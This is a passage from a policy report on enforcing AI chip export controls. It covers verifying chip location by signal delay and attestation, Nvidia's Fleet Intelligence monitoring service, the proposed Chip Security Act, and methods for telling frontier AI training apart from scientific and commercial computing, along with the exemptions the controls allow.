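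Under the H200 rule, a laboratory in Taiwan or the Netherlands cannot qualify to test chips, however competent it is. Yet chip testing is probably the easiest audit for countries to share, because a second laboratory can repeat the measurement and should get the same result. Accreditation bodies in many countries already recognise one another's laboratories under a common technical standard, ISO/IEC 17025. BIS could accept results from accredited laboratories in allied countries and retest a few of their samples.

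Hardware counts would be the next easiest. If Japanese officials verified a random sample of serial numbers in an Osaka data centre, American officials could accept the result, provided they could occasionally join the inspections. Customer checks are harder, because one government may know from secret intelligence that a company is a front and be unwilling to say so. Licensing decisions are the hardest, because a shared audit would let foreign officials second-guess a minister.

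Companies will object to sharing some of these records even with a friendly government. An operator's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and a chipmaker's serial numbers and delivery dates reveal its sales. Allied governments also have their own chip and cloud companies to protect. An agreement could limit what each authority passes on. For example, a German inspector might read the customer contracts in Frankfurt and tell BIS only the number of chips, the aggregate TPP available to restricted-country companies, and whether that aggregate exceeded 12 million.

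This would also ease the problem with data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not protect information about companies, but it covers the names of directors, individual owners and users, and many usage logs. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it has a basis such as an international agreement, although the operator may have other legal grounds for a transfer. A total in TPP contains no personal data. The names could stay in Germany unless an investigation required them, in which case the two governments could use their existing arrangements for legal assistance.

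China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese buyer of H200s may therefore need Beijing's permission to give the exporter a list of remote users if it knows that BIS will receive the list. If Beijing refused, the buyer could not meet the American conditions, and BIS would have grounds to reject the application. If Beijing agreed, BIS would have few independent ways to check the list.

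## Verifying where chips are

Location verification, meaning technical evidence of where a chip is after export, could fill the gaps between inspections. The most developed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message and uses that time to calculate the farthest away it could be. Nvidia already offers software that can remotely confirm the identity of its newest chips. Congress may soon require some form of verification for most exported AI chips.

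### Distance from delay

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a test between a chip and a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place. In outline it has three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result.
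3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took.

Maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within 750 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which would put the chip within 500 km, but a cautious auditor would use 750 km because some links are faster than ordinary fibre.

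The test can only place a chip somewhere within a circle on the map. The 750 km circle around Singapore covers all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, so the same reply could come from a data centre in Johor. The test can therefore rule out China, but it can't confirm that a chip is in Singapore when the licence requires it to be there.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip that replies after 30 milliseconds could be up to 4,500 km away, far enough to be in Shenzhen, but a chip in Singapore could take just as long if the network were busy or the route indirect. An auditor can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, because congestion only adds time. If every reply is slow, the auditor has a reason to ask questions but no evidence that the chip has moved.

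More landmarks help, because the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses ways to combine several measurements into one estimate, and notes that locating chips near the border of a restricted country may require unusually high accuracy. Hanoi, for example, is only about 135 km from China. A landmark there would have to receive a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out, which leaves very little time for processing by the network equipment or the chip.

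### The signing key and attestation

Without a signature, the test would show only that some computer was near the landmark. The manufacturer therefore gives each chip its own secret key for signing and keeps a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to produce one. The test works only if the secret key stays inside the chip. Signing also takes time, which the measurement cannot separate from travel time. A signing time of 3 milliseconds would add 450 km to the maximum distance.

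Cryptographic attestation uses such a key to prove which chip is replying and whether anyone has altered its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. In Nvidia's version, the chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration. An Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail.

Attestation alone does not verify location, because a chip would pass in Shenzhen as well as in Singapore. But it is better evidence of identity than a serial number on a label. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors confirm a chip's identity by attestation while it is switched on.

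### How delay tests compare with other methods

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Privacy | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay test | A maximum distance, often hundreds of kilometres | Low per chip | Reveals the chip's identity and rough location | Possible through a firmware update on some models |
| Satellite positioning | A few metres outdoors, but poor or no signal inside most data centres | A receiver and antenna for each server or chip | Reveals the exact location | Needs new hardware |
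| Inventory scan | Identifies connected chips; location may rest on the operator's records | Low | May reveal how heavily customers use the chips | Possible if the operator installs the software |
| Site visit | The exact building, on that day | High, mainly staff and travel | Inspectors see the premises and records | Yes |

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the delay test would cost under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The estimates do not seem to include the cost of following up failed tests, which could easily be larger. If 1% of a million chips failed to confirm their location in a given month, someone would have to investigate 10,000 cases, more than five times the number of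 end-use checks that BIS completed in all of fiscal year 2025.

Satellite positioning is also vulnerable to false signals, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed resistance to them as an unsolved research question. Delay tests are possible to evade too, and they cannot follow a chip in transit or in a warehouse, because the chip has to be switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register of where each chip should be, and more landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

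They rate delay tests as highly effective, the same as site visits. This seems generous, since they say the method has only a "rudimentary" prototype, on H100s. Their practical advice is more cautious. They would run delay tests continuously, ask for a video inspection if something looked wrong, and save site visits for the most serious cases.

They also suggest a method that needs no new software. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip that arrived within the deadline was probably already in the country. Data centres replace faulty chips anyway, at about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so a few extra removals would not disrupt them much. But the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and some operators would presumably dislike handing a customer's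 hardware to a foreign government.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for data centres that run Nvidia chips. The customer installs an open-source program on each server. According to Nvidia, the program is read-only and collects machine data such as power use, temperature, utilisation, errors and network status. It sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service also checks the chips' integrity by attestation, daily or on demand.

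The service supports attestation only on Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, and on the next generation, Vera Rubin. The agent can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but without attestation. Many of the known smuggling cases involve Hopper chips, and the service cannot cryptographically prove their identity. The prototype on H100s suggests that this limit comes from the service and not from the hardware.

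It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes "compute zones", groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country. New machines are unassigned until the customer puts them in a zone, so the recorded location appears to be the customer's label. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* mentions a December 2025 report that Nvidia had developed software to estimate location from network delays. The user guide does not describe this feature.

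Nvidia at first presented Fleet Intelligence as opt-in. It later made enrolment a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

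The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Nvidia's figures in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. For comparison, the servers in the Supermicro indictment could have held about 67,000. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia's figure measures how widely customers use the service, not how well it works against diversion. Nvidia has not given a timetable for the new requirement or explained how audits will check location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not announced penalties for refusing either.

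No one appears to have published an independent test of how well the service works against smuggling. An outside laboratory could measure how accurate its location estimates are, how often it loses contact with chips that have not moved, and how quickly it detects a chip that has moved. The open-source agent makes part of this easier because anyone can read its code to see what it collects, but Nvidia's cloud service would still need a separate audit.

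The requirement also leaves out American neoclouds and companies that run chips only for themselves. Someone who has bought smuggled servers is unlikely to volunteer to install the agent. The service is therefore most useful if Nvidia has a full list of the chips that should be reporting, so that it can see which ones aren't. Building that list is difficult when distributors and small resellers have handled the servers.

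### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills due to go into the annual defence act, would turn verification from Nvidia's policy into law. Until negotiators publish the final text, the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June as an addition to the House defence bill is the best guide to its contents. It sets three main deadlines for the Commerce Department, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

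- 210 days to report to Congress on possible methods and what they would cost
- 270 days to publish draft regulations
- one year to issue a final rule that requires a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips and servers when someone exports them or transfers them abroad

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original bill, allowed only 180 days and specifically required location verification. Huizenga's later text calls for any mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other the department names. Delay tests or periodic site audits would both qualify. An American company that keeps continuous control of its chips could instead certify that it still has them all. Amazon could therefore probably certify the chips in its Jakarta data centre, while an Indonesian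 competitor might need delay tests or inspections, unless the department judged it reliable enough to certify its own.

The department could keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad. This might be the most useful power in the bill, because inspectors often have no complete list to check a data centre against. The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

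The requirement covers only products designed or marketed for data centres and excludes ordinary central processors and network-switch chips. The department can waive the requirement if it would unduly burden American competitiveness, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis. The department must also consider whether to relax export controls for chips that carry a mechanism. Relaxing them would give buyers a reason to want one.

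The mechanism requirement does not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler who bought servers in Texas and secretly shipped them abroad, as in the Hao Global case, would start with hardware that needed no mechanism. Manufacturers might install the same firmware everywhere to keep production simple, but the bill would not require this. The requirement also does not clearly cover a chip that was already abroad before the rule and stays with the same owner, though the department could still ask where that chip was.

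### Objections and replies

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale and that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. Hoefer is right that location needs context, and better measurements will not provide it. This is a reason to combine location checks with checks on customers and workloads. Location still matters because smuggling a chip to Shenzhen is a violation whoever uses it there.

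His first point is weaker now because he was writing about the 2025 bill, and the 2026 text does not require real-time tracking and accepts audits instead. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites the demonstration on H100s as evidence that delay tests can work. However, a demonstration on a few chips does not show how many false alarms a million chips would produce. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, still described such features as "complex, costly, and unproven" in June 2026, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The companies that wrote to support the bill included GeoComply, which sells location checks, so both sides had a commercial interest.

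Security experts worry that any new channel into a chip could give attackers another way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the American government. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in Clipper in 1994. The comparison is only partly fair, because Clipper was designed to let officials read private messages, whereas a delay test needs only a signature. But firmware that handles messages from outside can still contain mistakes, and a mistake in every exported chip would be serious.

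Supporters reply that the bill rules out the worst designs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the text. Huizenga's version says that nothing in it may be construed "to direct" the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that limits where a chip works, or a mechanism that meaningfully weakens cybersecurity. The bill does not forbid these features, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched. A plain prohibition would answer the objection better.

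Honest customers would bear some of the burden. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that the new American rules were adding work for customers who had already passed background checks. But he was willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Other operators might accept the same exchange if BIS made it explicit, for example by processing licences faster for data centres that pass regular location checks.

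### China's response

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." In the following weeks, the press reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

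It is hard to say how much of this was about security, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips, and a warning about American tracking helps with that. The immediate cost to Nvidia would be limited. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. Distrust would cost more if it spread to buyers in the Gulf, India or Europe, who can choose where to buy and may not want an American company to know where all their chips are.

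### Who would run the servers and see the data

Avellar and Grunewald expect the chipmakers to set up the landmarks, exporters or end users to start each test, and BIS to decide when it wants one. This is practical because Nvidia can already check its chips' signatures. But Nvidia would be monitoring its own customers, and it also runs a cloud service, DGX Cloud. A foreign neocloud that installs Fleet Intelligence therefore sends utilisation data to a supplier that may also compete with it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The user guide gives a default retention period of 365 days, which customers can change.

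Host governments want information too. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. The same article mentions a Bloomberg report of Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte later confirmed that it had shipped those servers to a customer in Malaysia. A reply from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds, so Malaysian officials with access to location tests could have noticed that the chips no longer replied quickly to a nearby landmark and asked the customer why.

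A shared network of landmarks would be better than one run by BIS alone or a separate one for each country. If BIS ran all the landmarks, allied governments would have to accept American results about hardware on their own territory. If each government ran only its own, Washington would have to trust countries it considers a diversion risk. In a shared network, Malaysia and Singapore, for example, could each run a landmark that tests chips on both sides of the border, and compare results. A chip in Johor should reply quickly to both. If only one government reported a quick reply, they would know to check the server or the chip.

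The network would need to collect only the chip's identity, the time of the test and the maximum distance. It would not need temperatures, utilisation or the names of an operator's customers, so governments could keep it separate from Fleet Intelligence. As with customer records, the host country could keep the details and send BIS only totals, plus the identities of chips that repeatedly failed the test. The manufacturer would confirm signatures without seeing which company owned each chip, although it could often guess from its sales records.

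Allies could also ask for the same checks on chips in the United States. Huizenga's text exempts those chips, so a German data centre would have to account for its hardware while a competitor in Virginia would not. Extending the checks to American data centres would make the scheme easier to defend abroad. It would also help catch diversion that begins in the United States, but American cloud companies would probably oppose it.

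## Telling non-frontier computing from frontier training

A location check can show that a chip is in Johor, but not whether it is being used to train a language model or forecast the monsoon. Governments that want to restrict only frontier training, which uses about as much computation as training the most capable current models, need another way to recognise it, and six tests are available.

| Test | What it measures | Who can observe it | Benign use it blocks | Frontier use it misses |
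|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | One chip's peak arithmetic speed | Anyone with the data sheet | Simulations on data-centre chips | Training on many weaker chips |
| Number of chips | The size of a purchase or rental | Sellers, operators, customs | Large simulations and recommender systems | Training split between providers |
| Connections | How fast chips exchange data | Operators; inspectors on site | Weather models, whose chips also exchange data constantly | Training methods that need little communication |
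| Training computation | All the operations used to train a model | The developer; operators can estimate it | Very little today, but more as computing gets cheaper | Cheap improvements to an existing model |
| Stated purpose | What the user says the chips are for | The user | Projects that are hard to describe in advance | Training by anyone willing to lie |
| Identity | Who the user is and who owns it | Operators and governments, in part | A Chinese-owned hospital's image analysis | Training through a front company |

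Whether training counts as frontier depends on how much computation it uses, and only the developer knows that amount for certain. A chip's performance is easier to check, because a customs officer can look it up in minutes.

### From TPP to training computation

Outsiders can estimate training computation from the hardware's total processing performance (TPP):

Training computation = aggregate TPP × 10¹² ÷ bit length × utilisation × seconds

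Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training program achieves on average. The American limit on rented computing power, 12 million aggregate TPP, allows 757 H100s, each of which can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), they would do:

757 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, released in 2025. The table's figure for DeepSeek's V3 applies a standard rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, to DeepSeek's published totals of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens.

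| Training run or threshold | Operations | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 4 months |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 2 years |
| US reporting threshold, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ | about 11 years |
| Grok 3 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ | about 49 years |

These times assume that all the chips work on one model without interruption and that the developer uses 16-bit arithmetic. 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed, so at the same utilisation a company that rented 757 H100s for a full year could do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as many as it took to train GPT-4. So the limit seems to rule out training at the scale of Grok 3, but not at the scale of the best models of 2023.

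It is harder to say how far the limit is below today's frontier, because there seems to be no comparable public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's older figures are also outside estimates. An operator can at least calculate the maximum number of operations from its billing records, since no chip can exceed its peak speed. For 757 H100s over 90 days, the 16-bit maximum is about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

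### Why TPP does not separate science from AI

Many scientific programs use 64-bit numbers ("double precision"), which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. A climate model, for example, repeats its calculations over many time steps, so small rounding errors can build up. Neural networks can be trained with much less precise 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, because each training step is only an estimate of how to improve the model.

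TPP counts only a chip's highest score, so a chip that is strong in either kind of arithmetic can exceed the threshold. The table uses published peak speeds to show what some chips would score on 64-bit arithmetic alone.

| Chip | TPP | Score on 64-bit arithmetic alone | Share of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | about 1,250 | 25% |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | about 4,290 | 27% |
| AMD MI300A | about 15,700 | about 7,850 | 50% |
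| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | about 80 | 0.1% |

A laboratory that bought A100s or H100s for 64-bit work would need a licence for China because of the chips' low-precision speed, which it might never use. The 64-bit score can also overstate what science needs. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur and Kulkarni (2025) found that memory, not arithmetic, limited 81% of the jobs they studied on Perlmutter, an American research supercomputer.

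Chips for AI and chips for scientific computing are becoming more different. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. But exempting chips with a high share of 64-bit performance would exempt the MI300A, which has the highest share in the table and is about as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. Scientists are also moving towards lower precision where they can. The European weather centre ECMWF has used mainly 32-bit arithmetic in its forecasting model since 2021.

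The chip test is also weak at stopping AI development. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) called chip controls "leaky proxies", because Chinese developers could keep using chips below the thresholds. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent changes in American policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A buyer could then match one controlled chip with about four uncontrolled ones.

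A new chip design might eventually help. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that TPP limits restrict the whole chip, and proposes hardware that slows AI only when necessary. In principle, such a chip could run a simulation at full speed but not a large training program. This is still a research proposal, and exporters could not add it to chips already in service.

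### Number, connections, purpose and identity

Frontier training typically needs thousands of chips for many days, so the size of an order is useful evidence of whether a commercial customer plans to do it, but weaker evidence for a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of this test between states as low, because a state can break a large job into smaller ones that look innocent.

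The same work finds that fast connections inside a server are not much help either, since both training and inference (running a finished model) benefit from them. For larger systems, it describes network equipment that would let data flow only forwards, from chips holding a model's early layers to chips holding its later ones. This could permit inference, which only needs data to move in that direction, and prevent training, in which corrections also have to travel back. But it would probably require custom equipment, and nobody knows how easily an operator could get round it.

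Stated purpose is the only test that directly addresses what a customer intends to do, but it is also the easiest to fake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that export controls assume somebody can verify an item's use after sale, but provide no means of doing so. A seller can check whether the size of an order fits its stated purpose. A hospital's request for 5,000 H100s to read X-rays warrants questions, while a request for eight is plausible and of little concern even if the hospital is lying.

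A customer's identity is easier to verify because companies leave ownership and payment records, but it is a poor test of frontier training. An identity test treats a Chinese carmaker's crash simulation the same as a Chinese AI developer's training run, and an American or Emirati developer can pass it while training the largest model in the world. BIS's limit on rented computing power combines identity with quantity, which is better than using either alone because small Chinese customers can still rent chips.

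### Recognising training from outside

Researchers have recently tried to identify workloads from their physical effects, without reading the customer's code or data:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on 1,404 runs of AI and other programs.
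- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200. They recorded five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but needed no examples of training. The method records permitted work and flags anything that looks different.
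- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training in the power supply of a whole data centre. Thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, which makes power use rise and fall about once a second.

| Study | Tested on | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false positives | Detected 43–87% |
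| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | False positives of 0.6% for text generation and 0.1% for an idle chip | Detected at least 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data | Detected at least 96%, with 1% false alarms | Detected 27% in five minutes and 87% within a day |

The results are encouraging, but no test involved anything like a real AI data centre, where false alarms could be a serious problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 757 chips would produce about 86 false alarms an hour. An auditor could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips that appear to be training at the same time, since a large training run needs many chips at once. A single meter for the building would also produce far fewer alarms to investigate.

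Disguising a training run usually slows it or requires more computation. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The strongest disguise in the simulated data centre did not slow the chips, but in small experiments it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. That might deter a company that pays for its chips by the hour, but it would matter less to a government with spare capacity.

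Detection methods need more testing on scientific computing. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 runs of programs such as particle simulations, and their classifier generally distinguished them from training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a regular rhythm, including some large batches of inference, can trigger their detector. Their method would suit a data centre that serves a few known models, but a university might have to record hundreds of permitted programs and update the collection whenever a researcher wrote a new one. An incomplete collection causes false alarms, and training hidden among the permitted recordings can make the monitor miss later training.

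All these methods are meant to detect whether a chip is training. To tell whether the training is frontier-scale, an auditor also has to know the amount of computation, and electricity use is a poor guide to that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured A100s and calculated how much undeclared work a power reading might miss. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format. The figure fell to 5.9% if the auditor could also repeat the declared work and impose strict operating conditions. For most purposes it would be simpler to estimate the computation by multiplying the number of chips that appear to be training by their peak speed and the time.

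Customers' privacy depends on which sensor is used. The built-in counters show how busy a customer's chips are but do not expose a model's parameters or training data. Their main weakness is that the operator's software can falsify the readings unless the chip protects them. An external sensor avoids this problem but needs physical access, and a fast one can pick up too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered model designs, parameters and users' text from physical signals. Their own detector worked almost as well when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a regulator could reasonably insist on a slower sensor. The building's power meter is probably the least intrusive option.

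Network traffic is another form of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would take a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. An auditor would not need to store the traffic, but checking a fingerprint could still mean showing somebody confidential data. The design is only schematic, so it has no error rates to compare with those above.

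### Hard cases

Suppose a research institute runs a climate simulation on 2,000 H100s for several months. The cluster has an aggregate TPP of 31.7 million and its chips exchange data constantly, so it looks like frontier training by chip performance, number and connections. It could also be switched quickly to training a model. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer runs weather and climate models, and in 2025 Swiss universities also used it to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Still, 2,000 H100s could do only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than a third of the total used to train GPT-4. Officials could be fairly relaxed about such a cluster if a known institution ran it and kept job records.

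Protein modelling is difficult in another way, because it mixes science and AI. *Minos* (2026), a study of how programs use computing power, includes DeePMD, which adds deep learning to molecular simulation, and OpenFold, which predicts how proteins fold. Neither fits neatly into a "scientific simulation" category. Training a protein model can also take a lot of computing. EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train its ESM3 model, which 757 H100s could do in about six weeks. That is far less computation than frontier training uses, though the biological risks are a separate question.

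A large recommender system may occupy thousands of chips and train continually on what customers click. A perfect training detector would flag it because it is in fact training, and the operator would then have to prove what the system was learning. Much of a traditional recommender consists of huge tables of users and products, so it often needs memory more than arithmetic. But recommenders are becoming less distinct from language models in this respect. In 2024 Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters, built from components similar to those in language models. BIS excludes commercial recommenders based on their purpose, and no hardware measurement can currently replace that judgement.

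Fine-tuning is hard to classify by counting computation. Fine-tuning an open model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of company documents takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 37 hours on one server with eight H100s. If officials count only the new work, the job is trivial, even when the original model was among the best in the world. If they also count the original training, a small law firm that adapts a powerful open model counts as a frontier developer. Counting only the new work seems better, because an export control on chips cannot undo the model's release.

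Mass inference also counts as non-frontier use if the definition is based on training. A company could run a chatbot for millions of people on 10,000 chips without improving its model at all. However, developers now train models partly by having them produce many answers and rewarding the good ones. The chips that produce the answers are doing inference, and may be in a different building from those that update the model. A detector could therefore classify nearly every chip correctly and still miss that the operation as a whole was training, so an auditor would have to find out where the answers went.

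Finally, a developer can spread training across sites. Ten unrelated data centres that each provided 757 H100s could together do about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, slightly more than GPT-4 took, if connecting them caused no loss of speed. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers across three continents, but this took only about 6 × 10²² operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes such training as fairly easy to detect when one provider owns all the sites. Separate providers would have to compare customer records, which raises problems of confidentiality and competition law. They could instead report large customers to a regulator, which would add up each customer's computing use without revealing one provider's business to another.

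### Harm below the frontier

Critics of a frontier-only control can fairly say that dangerous work often needs much less computation. The 2023 American executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Eight servers with 64 H100s in total could perform 10²³ operations in about 46 days. *Mind the Gap* (2024) discusses military surveillance and targeting with general-purpose AI models, which an army can adapt without training one from scratch. A nuclear-weapons simulation may involve no AI.

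The reply is that limits on computing power are the wrong tool for most of these dangers. A limit low enough to stop a 64-chip project would also restrict ordinary university groups, hospitals and start-ups, and a determined state would probably find 64 chips anyway. Controls on weapons-related uses already apply to much smaller quantities. Under a policy BIS published in May 2025, which Mondaq summarises, a foreign company can be added to the Entity List for training a model for a Chinese company if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The policy is not limited to frontier models.

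That reply is persuasive for small AI projects, although controls on use work only when somebody knows about the use. It is less persuasive for weapons simulation, where a larger machine can make a real difference. BIS has a separate control for this, covering supercomputers in restricted countries that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second in a limited space. About 1,500 H100s would reach that speed, so an institute with a cluster that large should have to show who uses it and for what, even if it never trains an AI model.

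## Exemptions for science and ordinary business

No test can yet reliably distinguish frontier training from other computing, so BIS has used narrower exemptions to spare ordinary users. Some depend on the chip, others on the data centre, the customer's purpose or the size of the order. BIS designed none of the main exemptions for science, although a few help scientists.

### The main exemptions

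| Exemption | Limit | Paperwork | How BIS can check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chips (October 2023) | TPP below 4,800, and neither designed nor marketed for data centres | None | Data sheets and advertising | In force |
| Notified sales (October 2023) | Lower-tier data-centre chips, and gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more | Notice before sales to restricted countries; none for some other countries | BIS reads the notice and can demand a licence | Apparently in force, but no help under the data-centre control |
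| Pre-approved data centres (October 2024) | Set for each operator | One long application, then regular reports | Site visits | Removed in November 2026 |
| Low-volume exception (January 2025) | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | No licence application, but a yearly total to stay within | Adding up several sellers' records | Removed in November 2026 |
| Commercial recommender systems (November 2026) | No stated limit on computing power; the system may only rank, filter or suggest | A filing with BIS | Suppliers' enquiries | In force, though BIS's text is inconsistent |

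Consumer chips involve the least paperwork because the note to entry 3A090 excludes most gaming cards. This helps a student who trains small models more than a climate scientist, since gaming cards are slow at the 64-bit arithmetic that climate models often use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for chips just inside the entry. BIS split the exception in two in April 2024, according to a press release on Publicnow (2024), and one part, Advanced Computing Authorized, requires no notice. Under the other part, an exporter notifies BIS 25 days before shipping to a restricted country, and BIS can use that time to demand a licence. Nvidia made a slower RTX 5090 for China that stays outside the entry, which suggests that it did not expect BIS to allow the full version.

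The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, added the low-volume exception. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year for each final recipient, in any number of shipments. That is 1,699 H100s, though people usually quote 1,700.

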